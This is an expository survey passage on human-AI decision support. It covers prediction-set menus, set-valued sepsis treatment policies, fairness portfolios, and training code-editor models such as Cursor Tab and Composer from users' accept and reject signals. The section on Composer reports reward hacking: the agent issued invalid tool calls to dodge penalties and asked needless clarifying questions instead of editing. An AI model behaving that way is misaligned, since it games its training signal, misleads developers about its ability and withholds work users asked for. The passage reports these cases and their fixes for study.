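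The same theorem covers any number of items, as long as the menu has two and both partners are equally accurate. When their accuracy differs, a person who is right 66.5% of the time can benefit from an algorithm that is right only 60% of the time. But if the algorithm is the better partner, the person no longer improves the result once the algorithm alone is right more than about 70.5% of the time. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses a different model and reaches a related conclusion, that complementarity is possible only if an AI system becomes good enough to help people before it becomes good enough to replace them. The range in which this holds shrinks as the person and the AI share more information.

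These results seem to conflict with the wildfire study, where players improved on an agent that was much better than they were. The most likely explanation is that the menus varied in length. Donahue and colleagues' algorithm always shows the same number of items, whereas the wildfire system leaves the player no choice when one tile is clearly best. Players chose only when the agent's scores were close, which is when a wrong choice probably does the least harm. It may also matter that a good second choice still earns credit in the game's score, while in the theory anything but the best item is a failure. Straitouri and colleagues didn't test these explanations, and they list the causes of complementarity as a question for future research.

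The theory also implies a risk in listing a menu in the algorithm's order of preference. If the person treats that order as correct and only adds errors of their own, the partnership always does worse than the algorithm alone. When the order influenced the person less, simulations with five items still showed some gains, mostly with short menus. KnowNo lists options in order of score, which makes this kind of influence more likely. The wildfire game fades the excluded tiles on the map and leaves the rest unchanged, so players can't easily tell which tile the agent prefers.

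### Forcing people to stay on the menu

The wildfire study had no condition in which players could overrule the agent, so it doesn't show whether forcing them to choose from the menu was necessary. An earlier experiment tested this with pictures. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) asked 2,751 people to identify the object in distorted photographs, with 16 possible categories. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and an image classifier was right 84.8% of the time. The researchers used conformal prediction to build menus of categories from the classifier's scores. Some participants had to choose from the menu, while others could also select "Other" and name any category.

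People who had to stay on the menu did better than people who could choose "Other", at every setting that gave good results. The researchers attribute this to people rarely using "Other" well. Those with the option found the right answer outside an incomplete menu less often than they gave a wrong answer when the right one was on the menu. This comparison is not quite fair to the "Other" option, because some of those wrong answers were ordinary mistakes among the listed categories. But the main result rests on 194,407 answers, and it suggests that people who are worse than the classifier often overrule it when they shouldn't.

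Voluntary advice is another option for tasks with many steps. The algorithm in *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2025) extracts good strategies from records of past work and gives them to people as short tips. Comparing such tips with mandatory menus in the same game would show how much restricting players' choices contributes to their performance.

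### When the menu leaves out the right option

People who must choose from a menu can get a case wrong that they would have got right alone. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) call this counterfactual harm in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*. They assume that shortening a menu never hurts as long as the right answer stays on it. The rate of harm is then the share of cases in which the person would have been right alone and the menu leaves out the right answer. Researchers can estimate this rate from people's unaided answers before anyone uses the system.

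In the picture data, every setting that shortened the menus caused some harm. The settings with the highest accuracy also exceeded a 1% limit on harm, so staying under that limit means accepting more mistakes overall. The estimates depend on an assumption that nobody can check directly, because the same person can't answer the same question for the first time both with and without help. A weaker assumption, which experiments can check, often gives only a wide range for the rate of harm.

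Nobody has measured this kind of harm in the wildfire game. Even with an average improvement of 30%, there may have been many turns on which a player saw the right tile but couldn't select it.

The wildfire rule also limits the possible menus, because it can only remove tiles from the bottom of the agent's ranking. De Toni and colleagues show that the best menu may leave out a higher-ranked option while keeping lower ones. In their example, three answers have probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. When the first answer is right, the expert can only guess among the options. When the second or third is right, the expert sometimes picks the first by mistake but never confuses the second with the third. The best menu that follows the ranking contains all three answers, and the expert is right 49% of the time. A menu with just the second and third raises this to 60%.

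Finding the best menu is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case, and even getting close to the best is hard. De Toni and colleagues propose a greedy algorithm that uses data on which answers an expert tends to confuse. The menu it produces is always at least as accurate, by the algorithm's own estimate, as one that follows the ranking. But higher accuracy doesn't remove the harm. In the example, the expert is certain to be wrong whenever the first answer is right.

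Another approach is to let the person help make the menu. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), the person and the AI system build the set of answers together, with the explicit aim of avoiding counterfactual harm. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) extends this to several rounds, where the system tries to add answers the person missed without losing those the person already had.

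### What the method would need outside a game

The wildfire players never compared two outputs, but the method still took a lot of human effort. The study cost £5,280 and involved 1,600 people for up to 20 minutes each, or as much as 530 hours in total. Christiano and colleagues needed at most five hours of human time per task to train a system with comparisons. Much of the difference is because Straitouri and colleagues wanted to measure results across the whole range of ε. A team that only needed one good setting could use fewer games, but someone would still have to choose an action on every turn for as long as the system was in use.

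In the game itself, letting the agent play alone would take much less human effort, though it would lose 2% more forest. Forced menus make more sense when a person has to make the decision anyway, for legal reasons or because some of the information never reaches the computer. The fair comparison is then with an unaided person, and people did much better with the menus than without help.

Tuning also requires an outcome measure that arrives quickly. Each game lasts a couple of minutes and ends with a score, so the algorithm can try settings that may turn out to be poor over thousands of games. A hospital might wait months to learn how a patient fared, and it couldn't ethically experiment so freely. The agent also had the advantage of training in a simulator with the same rules as the game. Straitouri and colleagues say that their method does at least as well on average as the person or the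 agent alone, since the range of ε includes both extremes. That holds only if the tuning finds the right ε and conditions stay the same afterwards.

The researchers describe the task as a toy. Their system uses the same ε in every situation and works only with a list of separate actions, not a continuous choice such as how far to turn a wheel. The participants were novices with a few minutes' training. Experienced firefighters would do better than they did without menus, so menus would probably help them less. Experts might also notice things that the simulator leaves out, such as a road that could stop the fire. That would make them better partners for the agent, but denying them the right tile would also do more harm.

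## Sets of near-equivalent treatments and small portfolios of policies

In the wildfire game, everyone agreed on what to save, but doctors and patients often care about things that an outcome measure leaves out. A system that learns from hospital records may aim only at survival, because survival is clear and easy to measure, but two doses that save equally many patients can have very different side effects. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Tang, Modi and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the system learn every treatment whose expected outcome is nearly as good as the best, and let the clinician choose among them. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) instead computes a few whole policies that balance total benefit and fairness differently, and planners choose one before the system starts work. Neither method trains a reward model on people's comparisons.

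### What counts as nearly as good

A set-valued policy gives each state, such as a patient's condition, a set of one or more permitted actions. Milani Fard and Pineau (2014), in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, introduced the idea and judged each set by the worst choice a person could make from it. Tang and colleagues use the same measure:

$$V^\pi(s) = \min_{a \in \pi(s)} Q^\pi(s,a), \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[V^\pi(s')\right]$$

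Here $\pi(s)$ is the menu in state $s$, $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next state, and $\gamma$ is a discount that makes later rewards count slightly less. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected total if the person takes action $a$ now and then makes the worst permitted choice at every later step. The policy is near-optimal if, in every state,

$$V^\pi(s) \ge (1-\zeta)\,V^*(s)$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the best achievable value and $\zeta$ is the share of it that the designers are willing to give up.

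The margin is a percentage because a fixed loss matters more to a sicker patient. With ζ at 5%, a patient with a 90% chance of survival could lose at most 4.5 percentage points, and a patient with a 20% chance at most 1 point.

### Why the menu today depends on the menu tomorrow

Suppose a patient needs two treatments in a row, the value is the chance of survival, and ζ is 5%.

| First treatment | Survival with each possible second treatment | Best | Worst permitted |
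|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90%, 87%, 80% | 90% | 87% |
| B | 88%, 84% | 88% | 84% |
| C | 87%, 80% | 87% | 87% |

We start with the second menu. After A, an option needs at least 95% of 90%, or 85.5%, so the 80% option drops out. After B, the threshold is 83.6%, so both options stay. After C, only the 87% option stays.

The best first treatment leads to 90%, so the threshold for the first menu is also 85.5%. The first menu contains A and C but not B, because a doctor who chose B and then the 84% option would stay on the menu at both steps and still miss the threshold. B would pass if the doctor were certain to choose the best second treatment, and its best case is better than C's. The designers could have kept B by removing the 84% option from the menu that follows it, but this rule fills the later menus before the first.

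The problem grows with the number of steps. If a system ignored later choices and allowed a 5% loss at each of 18 decisions, the patient could end up with 40% of the original value. A simple safeguard is to assume that every future state will be worth 95% of its best value. This keeps the guarantee but removes too many options. In the example, it would leave only A on the first menu.

### Learning the sets from records

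Milani Fard and Pineau's method requires the probability that each action leads to each state, and its search time grows exponentially with the number of states and actions. Tang and colleagues learn the sets directly from recorded or simulated experience. They first estimate $V^*$ with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, then estimate the worst-case values in a second round of learning.

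Each update uses one observed step, in which action $a$ in state $s$ led to reward $r$ and state $s'$. The algorithm lists the actions in $s'$ whose current estimates are at least $(1-\zeta)V^*(s')$. It takes the lowest estimate on that list and moves its estimate for the earlier action towards $r$ plus that number, discounted:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \min_{a' \in \pi(s')} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

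where α sets the size of the step. If no action qualifies, it uses the highest estimate instead, as ordinary Q-learning does.

Tang and colleagues prove that this converges to a unique set-valued policy when rewards are never negative and the process can't return to an earlier state. The proof works backwards from the end, as in the example. The set always includes the best action.

With loops, there may be no solution. In one of their counterexamples, ζ is 20%, γ is 0.9, and going right from a certain state ends the task with a reward of 1. Going left leads to a state from which the person can come back. Coming back and then going right is worth 0.81, which is above the threshold of 0.8, so "left" belongs on the menu. But once "left" is on the menu, the person could loop forever and earn nothing, so it doesn't belong. Tang and colleagues suggest including the time step in the state, which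 removes the loops.

### Results on simulated tasks and sepsis records

The simplest test was a chain of four decisions with four actions each. With a 1% margin the menus had 1.5 actions on average, with 5% they had 2.75, and with 10% they included all four. In a grid game about crossing a frozen lake, the algorithm found several routes of nearly equal value and stayed within the margin. Ignoring later choices exceeded the margin when it was set below 4% and added few actions, while the simple safeguard found no alternatives. On a chain with loops, the algorithm worked with margins up to 10% but did not converge at 20%.

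The clinical data came from 20,940 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a severe infection that damages the organs. Every four hours, doctors had chosen one of five levels of intravenous fluid and one of five levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers grouped the patients' conditions into 750 states and, for each state, allowed only treatments that doctors had used in it at least five times. The reward was +100 for survival and −100 for death. With a 5% margin, half the states had more than one treatment on the menu.

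Tang and colleagues estimated how well the policies would have done from the records of patients whom doctors had treated in their own way.

| Policy | First estimate | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Best single treatment | 91.6 | 92.2 |
| Choice from near-equivalent sets | 84.3 | 89.7 |

The patients' actual average was 73.1. If we ignore the discount, 73 corresponds to about 87% survival and 92 to about 96%, so the best policy would have prevented more than two thirds of the deaths, which is hard to believe. Tang and colleagues acknowledge the limits of such estimates and say they aimed to find reasonable alternatives, not the best treatment for sepsis. By the first estimate, the sets also reduced the value by 8%, more than the 5% that the margin allows even for the worst choices. The theorem doesn't cover this case, since some rewards are negative and patients can return to earlier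 states.

Many of the sets made clinical sense, such as those that grouped similar amounts of fluid. Oddly, though, the highest doses of both fluid and vasopressors often counted as nearly equivalent to no treatment. Tang and colleagues suggest that the patients in these cases were so ill that treatment made little difference. Another possible cause is that doctors treat the sickest patients differently for reasons that the records only partly capture, a problem that Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, considers central to this field.

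Healthier patients had longer menus, perhaps because the choice of treatment matters less when a patient is stable. The scoring also favours this result. For a patient with a 90% chance of survival, the value is 80 and the margin allows survival to fall by two percentage points. At 60%, the value is 20 and the margin shrinks to half a point. Below 50%, the value is negative and the rule can't offer a choice. Scoring survival as 1 and death as 0 would avoid this.

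### Have clinicians used such sets?

None of these studies tested the sets with clinicians. A critical-care physician on Tang's team helped interpret the results, but no doctor used the menus to treat a patient. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) lists Tang's study, along with work on ventilation, heart disease and chemotherapy, as "Retrospective evaluation only". Milani Fard and Pineau built menus from a depression trial with more than 4,000 patients. For the mildest cases at the second stage of treatment, a 1% margin left only cognitive therapy, and a 2% margin added three drug options. They wanted to test the menus with physicians, but such studies were too costly, so they used a web-search game instead, in which hints from the sets helped players on three of four target words.

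A menu can also include several treatments because the data can't tell them apart. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case for single decisions. One of its methods keeps any treatment whose plausible range of outcomes overlaps with the leading candidate's. Suppose the ranges for three drugs are 62–70%, 58–66% and 50–60%. The second drug stays because its upper limit is above the first drug's lower limit of 62%, and the third is dropped because its upper limit is below it. More data would narrow the ranges and shorten the menu until only real ties remained, whereas Tang's sets would keep a slightly worse treatment however much data there was.

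Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues applied their methods to 18,538 cycles of fertility treatment, with six possible hormone doses. Most patients had several doses on their menus, so a doctor could choose the lowest to reduce the risk of overstimulating the ovaries. The researchers also used 32,480 accident records, where the decision was whether to give a massive transfusion. The estimated results were close to what doctors had achieved, and the selected method left the decision entirely to the doctor in 15% of test cases.

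No doctors chose from these sets, so the researchers had to assume how doctors would choose. One assumption is that doctors pick at random, which gives a pessimistic estimate if real doctors do better than chance. The other is that doctors keep their past habits but choose only from the menu. Neither assumption accounts for the possibility that a menu would change those habits.

Randomized trials have tested related tools for choosing antidepressants. In *Artificial Intelligence in Depression–Medication Enhancement (AID-ME)*, Benrimoh, Whitmore and colleagues (2025) report a trial that gave clinicians a system that predicts the chance of remission with each drug. According to the journal's summary, the result is "preliminary evidence" that such a system can improve outcomes. In 2026, Andrea Cipriani and colleagues published a trial of another tool for personalizing the choice. Patients were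 more likely to continue with the drugs chosen this way, according to Psychiatric News' *Patients are more likely to continue antidepressants chosen by a decision support tool*. These trials show that researchers can test treatment-choice software in ordinary care, but neither tested Tang's method. Zhao describes healthcare reinforcement learning in general as "rich in policies but poor in intervention evidence".

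### Scoring policies by total benefit and fairness

When a policy affects many people, planners may agree on how to measure each group's benefit but disagree on how to combine the measurements. Kim and colleagues use a family of formulas called p-means. For $N$ groups with benefits $x_1, \dots, x_N$,

$$f(x,p) = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 1$, the formula is the ordinary average, or utilitarian welfare. As $p$ falls, worse-off groups count for more. At $p = 0$ the formula becomes the geometric mean, or Nash welfare, and at $-\infty$ it becomes the benefit of the worst-off group, or egalitarian welfare.

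Suppose two districts share a health service and there are three possible policies:

| Policy | District 1 | District 2 | p = 1 | p = 0 | p = −∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 2 | 6 | 4.47 | 2 |
| Y | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Z | 8 | 3.5 | 5.75 | 5.29 | 3.5 |

Each policy is best for one of the three values of $p$, but planners can drop X because Z achieves 96% of X's score even at $p = 1$. For every value of $p$, Y or Z achieves at least 95% of the best possible score. Kim and colleagues call such a set of policies an α-approximate portfolio, where α is the guaranteed share of the best score.

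Benefits can also vary by chance, so planners must decide whether to score each run or the long-run averages. If a coin toss decides which of two districts gets everything, their averages are equal but every run is unfair. Scoring each run makes sense for a policy that will run once, and scoring the averages for one that will run many times.

### How the algorithm covers every value of p

The algorithm starts by finding the best policy for $p_0 = -\ln N / \ln(1/\alpha)$. This policy is also good enough for every lower $p$, because the formula is close enough to the minimum at and below $p_0$. The algorithm then searches for a higher $p$ up to which the policy is still good enough, finds a new best policy there, and repeats until $p$ reaches 1.

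The search doesn't need to test every value of $p$, because p-means never fall as $p$ rises. If a policy's score at one value is at least α times the best possible score at a higher value, the policy also scores at least α times the best possible at every value in between. Its own score there is no lower than at the lower value, and the best possible score is no higher than at the upper value.

With two districts and α at 0.9, the algorithm starts at about −6.6, where Y is best. It then moves to about −0.9, where Z is best. It later finds that Z is good enough up to 1, so the portfolio is Y and Z.

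The proof limits the size of the portfolio to roughly

$$1 + \frac{2\ln\kappa}{\ln(1/\alpha)}$$

where κ is the ratio of the largest possible reward to the smallest. If κ is 10, that is about 45 policies for α = 0.9 and about eight for α = 0.5. The limit doesn't depend on the number of groups. A Pareto front, the more usual summary, contains every policy that can't be improved for one group without making another worse off, and it is often too large to compute or compare.

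### Three tests of the portfolios

Kim and colleagues tested the algorithm in simulations of a taxi that serves four routes, aid to 12 groups of neighbourhoods after a disaster, and a health programme in India. The health programme, run by the charity ARMMAN, sends automated voice messages about maternal and child health. Health workers can also phone a limited number of people each week to keep them listening. The simulation of this programme used real data on 2,100 people over 12 weeks.

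The table shows each portfolio's score as a share of the best possible score, at the value of $p$ where that share is lowest. The algorithm that needs less computation searches for a best policy only once per policy in the portfolio.

| Setting | One policy | Three policies | Largest portfolio | Searches for the largest | Cheaper algorithm, same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 66% | 97% | 10 policies, 99% | 144 | 92% |
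| Disaster aid | 71% | 94% | 5 policies, 100% | 62 | 92% |
| Health calls | 92% | 98% | 7 policies, 100% | 69 | 99% |

No portfolio had more than ten policies. Random portfolios of the same size did much worse, reaching 63% with five policies for disaster aid and 67% with seven for health calls.

The percentages compare each portfolio with the best policy in a pool the researchers had already prepared, with 10,000 policies for disaster aid and 200 for health calls. A better policy outside the pool wouldn't change the percentages. The theorem requires positive rewards, but the taxi's rewards include zeros and penalties. For the taxi, a portfolio of eight policies with a target of 90% reached only 87%, which Kim and colleagues attribute to randomness in training.

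For the health calls, a single policy was within 8% of the best for every value of $p$, so a planner who cared only about these scores would gain little from having more policies to choose from. But policies with similar scores can help different people, and Kim and colleagues show a portfolio of three policies that affect age and education groups differently. No planners chose between policies in their experiments.

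### Choosing at every step or once

A sepsis patient's record in Tang's data covers up to 72 hours, or 18 decisions, so a hospital with 1,000 such patients would make up to 18,000 decisions, though about half the states have only one treatment on the menu. A health-programme planner would choose one policy, which would then determine whom to call for 12 weeks. Doctors would be choosing treatments anyway, so menus add less work than these figures suggest.

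Choosing at every step lets a doctor respond to an allergy or to what a patient said that morning. A planner who has chosen a policy can't make such adjustments, but can see how the policy treats whole groups over time. Someone choosing whom to phone each week might neglect one group without noticing. A poor choice of policy affects everyone until somebody replaces it, whereas a poor choice from a menu affects one patient. The margin also limits the harm from a poor menu choice if the estimates are right.

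The doctor has to compare a few treatments for one person and trust that they are nearly equal on survival. The planner has to interpret forecasts for many people, but doesn't need to understand p-means if the forecasts show what each group would get. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that separate figures are also easier to question than a single score. If a robot breaks a vase, reporting that swerving would have scored 3.451 points lower explains little. Reporting that swerving would have raised the risk of hitting the dog by 0.5% is more useful, because the owner might consider that increase acceptable.

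A third possibility is to choose a policy at intervals. *Multi-Objective Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Infectious Disease Control* (Wan, Zhang and Song, 2020) describes a tool that would let officials do this during an epidemic. At each decision point, the tool updates its estimate of how fast the disease spreads under each level of restrictions. It computes policies that weigh infections against economic costs differently, and shows the likely range of both for each policy. Officials choose one, and can choose again at the next decision point with newer data. This takes more of their time than choosing once, but they don't have to commit to a trade-off before they know how serious the epidemic is.

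### Who decides what can be on the menu

The people who define the objectives also decide which options can appear. A patient might accept a 10% lower chance of survival to avoid severe side effects, but the doctor would never see that option with a 5% margin. In the disaster simulation, each group's score combines the share of its needs met with its share of the aid, and has no term for how soon the aid arrives. The p-means also treat all groups alike, so no value of $p$ can prioritize a group on the grounds that planners neglected it in the past. Hayes and colleagues object to single reward functions because such functions leave engineers to make decisions that belong to others. A menu gives some of those decisions back, but engineers still choose the objectives.

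One reply is to give doctors the menus for several margins side by side, as Milani Fard and Pineau suggest, so that they can use a wider one when they trust their own judgement more. The wider menus would include the treatment with a lower chance of survival, but they would also include treatments that are simply worse.

Designers can also add objectives, such as side effects, and compute policies for different trade-offs between them. This helps with any concern that someone anticipated and found a way to measure. The weights and measurements still involve judgements. Zhao recommends that researchers record who chose the objective and whose outcomes count, then test whether small changes to the reward produce very different policies. If they do, the menu reflects the designers' choices more than the medical evidence.

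The most direct reply is to let people choose something that isn't on the menu. In earlier experiments, people did better when they had to choose from the menu, but those tasks had an agreed right answer or score. When the objective is in doubt, a doctor who rejects every option may have seen something the designers missed. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes that the AI system learn from such overrides, with the clinician as its teacher, until its recommendations include the judgement that led doctors to reject earlier ones. The method works by updating a reward model, which the other methods in this section avoid using.

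## Learning from accepted and rejected suggestions in a code editor

When a doctor rejects every treatment on a menu, the system's developers get feedback without asking for it. Researchers call this implicit feedback, and programmers give it all day. Many code editors suggest the next change while a programmer types, and the programmer either accepts the suggestion with one key or ignores it and keeps typing. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, uses this feedback to train two models: Tab, which suggests edits, and Composer, an agent that carries out whole requests. Tab needs no reward model or paid labellers, because a simple rule turns each acceptance or rejection into a number. But the method needs very many users, and they sometimes accept bad code and reject good code.

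### When a suggestion is worth showing

Tab runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor. It predicts the user's next edit, then shows either the prediction or nothing. Showing nothing is often right, because the user's intent may not be clear from the code so far, and wrong suggestions are distracting.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing the suggestion earns on average

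$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

A suggestion with a 20% chance of acceptance has an average reward of -0.05, and one with a 40% chance has an average reward of 0.15. The best policy therefore shows a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. To set a different threshold $t$, developers would use a reward of $1-t$ for an accepted suggestion and $-t$ for a rejected one. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on jumps to other places in the code.

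Tab learns from this reward by a policy gradient method, which adjusts the model in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \,\right]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the user's code, $a$ is the model's action, $r$ is the reward, and $\theta$ is the model's weights. The gradient term is the change in the weights that makes the same action more likely. Training moves the weights that way after a positive reward and the opposite way after a negative one, in proportion to the size of the reward. One acceptance thus counts as much as three rejections. If users accept 40 of 100 similar suggestions, the rewards total 15 and the model makes such suggestions more often. If they accept 20, the rewards total −5 and the model makes them less often.

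The formula averages over the actions of the model in training, so the data must come from that model. Suppose Tab used to fill in the wrong variable name and has just learned to fill in the right one. Yesterday's records contain many rejections of the wrong name, but not users' responses to the right one. Cursor therefore has to release each new version to users before it can take the next training step. Releasing a version and collecting the data takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, or roughly 25 to 33 million in that time.

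The version that Cursor announced in September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, and the benefit was fewer interruptions. If the old acceptance rate was 25%, for example, the number of rejected suggestions fell from 75 to about 54 for every 100 suggestions the old version made.

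### Filtering suggestions with a separate model

A simpler approach is to leave the suggestion model unchanged and train a second model to decide which suggestions to hide. Jackson and colleagues cite GitHub Copilot, a rival coding assistant whose source code Parth Thakkar examined in *copilot internals*. In 2022, Copilot used a logistic regression, a basic statistical model, with 11 inputs that included the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Jackson and colleagues guessed that the score was a predicted chance of acceptance. GitHub (2023) reported that a small model of this kind, running in the user's editor, reduced unwanted suggestions by 4.5%.

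A model that predicts whether a programmer will accept a suggestion is close to a reward model. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, trained such a model on two weeks of Copilot use by 535 programmers at Microsoft and used it to filter suggestions. On past records, the filter could have hidden 25% of the suggestions that programmers saw, and programmers had rejected about 95% of those. For 13% of suggestions, the filter could decide from the surrounding code alone, so Copilot wouldn't have needed to generate them.

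Mozannar and colleagues also worked out what the threshold should be if the aim is to save time. Under some simplifying assumptions, a suggestion isn't worth showing if its chance of acceptance is below

$$\frac{\text{time to check it} + \text{time spent waiting for it}}{\text{time to write the code after rejecting it} - \text{time to edit it after accepting it}}$$

Suppose a programmer who isn't waiting for a suggestion takes 3 seconds to check it. If the code would take 20 seconds to write, or 5 seconds to correct after accepting the suggestion, the chance of acceptance needed to show it is 3/15, or 20%. For shorter code that takes 8 seconds to write and 2 to correct, the threshold is 50%. A fixed threshold of 25% would hide some useful long suggestions and show too many short ones. But Mozannar and colleagues couldn't predict even the checking time well, so their filter uses only the chance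 of acceptance.

Tab's training can improve a bad suggestion, while a filter can only hide it. Cursor hasn't published a comparison with a filter, so it's unclear how much this matters. In *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete*, Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard (2024) made a similar comparison for ordinary text, using a reward that penalized the time a user spends reading each suggestion. For simulated users who accepted every correct suggestion, they found no evidence that reinforcement learning led to faster typing than a fixed confidence threshold. Real programmers are less predictable, but the result is a reason to try a filter first.

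### Why acceptance is a poor measure of quality

A rejection may depend more on what the programmer is doing than on the quality of the suggestion. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2022), an earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues, Copilot recorded a rejection whenever a user pressed Escape or typed something different. The researchers asked 21 programmers to review their sessions and label what they had been doing at each moment, such as thinking or looking at documentation. A model predicted acceptance correctly 62% of the time without these labels and 84% with them, but an editor can't detect most of what the labels describe.

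Acceptance also depends on how the editor displays a suggestion. Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports several randomized experiments that changed the editor but not the model. When the editor waited for the complete suggestion instead of revealing it gradually, users accepted 10% fewer suggestions. When it stopped showing ignored suggestions a second time in another form, users dismissed 22% fewer. A developer who trained on these responses without accounting for the display could mistake the effect of an editor change for an improvement in the model.

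Rewarding acceptance can also favour short, incomplete suggestions. If each line of a five-line suggestion has an independent 90% chance of being right, the whole has a 59% chance. Under Tab's simplified reward, the expected reward would be 0.34 for showing all five lines at once and 0.65 for each line shown separately. Mozannar and colleagues found this bias when they used a model that predicts acceptance to choose how much of a correct solution to show. They tested it on 164 programming problems, giving it the task description and up to three lines of the solution. Once the prompt included at least one line of code, the suggestion it rated highest covered no more than the first fifth of the solution on over 60 problems, and was a single token on at least 40. The model had learned only from Copilot's suggestions, which may have been short, but the result helps explain why Cursor's real reward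 takes size into account.

*Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026), a study of JetBrains' code editors, notes that switching between writing code and evaluating suggestions takes mental effort, and that developers often accept a suggestion and put off checking it. If they later delete the suggestion, a system that records only their first response still counts it as a success.

Measuring how much accepted code users keep is more informative than only counting acceptances. In one of Microsoft's experiments, a new Copilot model raised the number of accepted suggestions by 2.9%, which could easily be chance. But the number of accepted characters still in place after 30 seconds fell by 13%, a statistically significant drop. This measure is also biased, because longer suggestions raise it even if users keep the same share of them. *Mellum* (2025) describes how JetBrains pairs the acceptance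 rate with the share of all code that programmers write using completion. A model that made only a few safe suggestions would have a high acceptance rate but contribute little of the code.

### Composer and its five-hour cycle

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, may read files, run commands and change many parts of a program in response to one request, so its users do more than accept or reject a single edit. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cursor turns users' reactions to this work into rewards. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from conversations with the current version, calculates rewards from them and updates the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if it isn't noticeably worse. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

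Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by A/B testing, which gives different users different versions and measures how they respond.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edits remain in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

Edits that remain in the code are better evidence of a good suggestion than the key press that accepted them, because the user has had time to notice problems. However, unnoticed bugs also remain. The first two improvements are small, and Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error.

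Composer learns to program mainly on simulated coding tasks, and feedback from users then refines the model. Jackson and colleagues value real use because the person giving instructions is much harder to simulate than the computer. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training the next model by reinforcement learning in simulated sessions, with rewards for correct and concise code, coding style and communication. Cursor's *Composer 2.5*, released in May 2026, used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2.

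### How Composer avoided penalties

Composer twice learned to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. The first case involved tool calls, which the agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so a failure in such an example never counted against Composer. Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

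A policy gradient can produce this behaviour even though the broken calls received no reward. On hard tasks, most genuine attempts failed, so training made such attempts less likely. Because the probabilities of all possible actions add up to one, the broken calls, which training did not penalise, became more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples.

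The second case, asking too many clarifying questions, is harder to fix because Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, so a bad edit could lower the reward but a question couldn't. Composer therefore learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits. The share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if the developers hadn't noticed the decline while monitoring the system and changed the reward function to stop it.

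### What a question should earn

Any system that learns when to ask can develop the same habit if its reward is calculated as though the task ended with the question. Suppose a correct edit earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and an edit made now has a 40% chance of being correct. A useful question would raise that chance to 90%, and a pointless one would leave it at 40%. In the last column, the reward includes the edit made after the user answers and is reduced by 0.1 for the user's time.

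| What the system does | Reward if scoring stops at the question | Reward if scoring continues to the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Edits immediately | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Asks a useful question, then edits | 0 | 0.7 |
| Asks a pointless question, then edits | 0 | −0.3 |

If scoring stops at the question, both questions score the same, and higher than trying the edit. This rule also discourages useful questions on easier tasks. With a 70% chance of a correct edit, editing immediately earns 0.4 on average, so the system wouldn't ask even if a question could raise the chance to 90%.

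Developers should therefore reward a question according to the quality of the work that follows it, minus a penalty for interrupting the user. This is the same idea as the expected value of information. The penalty is hard to set because a question delays the work only briefly when the user is watching the screen, but much longer when the user is away. If the penalty is too high, the system will guess instead of asking. KnowNo avoids this problem by setting its threshold for asking from labelled cases rather than a reward.

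It also helps to test for both mistakes separately. Composer 2's developers have one set of tests for ambiguous requests and another for questions that the agent should answer without editing code. If a system can keep its success rate high by asking about every difficult case, that rate alone is weak evidence that the system works well.

### Who has enough users

Few companies have enough users to copy Tab's training. The 535 programmers in Mozannar and colleagues' study saw 168,807 suggestions in two weeks, and Tab handles that many requests in under 40 seconds. Not every request leads to a visible suggestion, but the difference is still very large. Jackson and colleagues report that the signal from Composer's users is noisy and that progress requires large batches of data. A company with a few hundred programmers has enough data to train a filter, but probably not enough to retrain the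 suggestion model every two hours.

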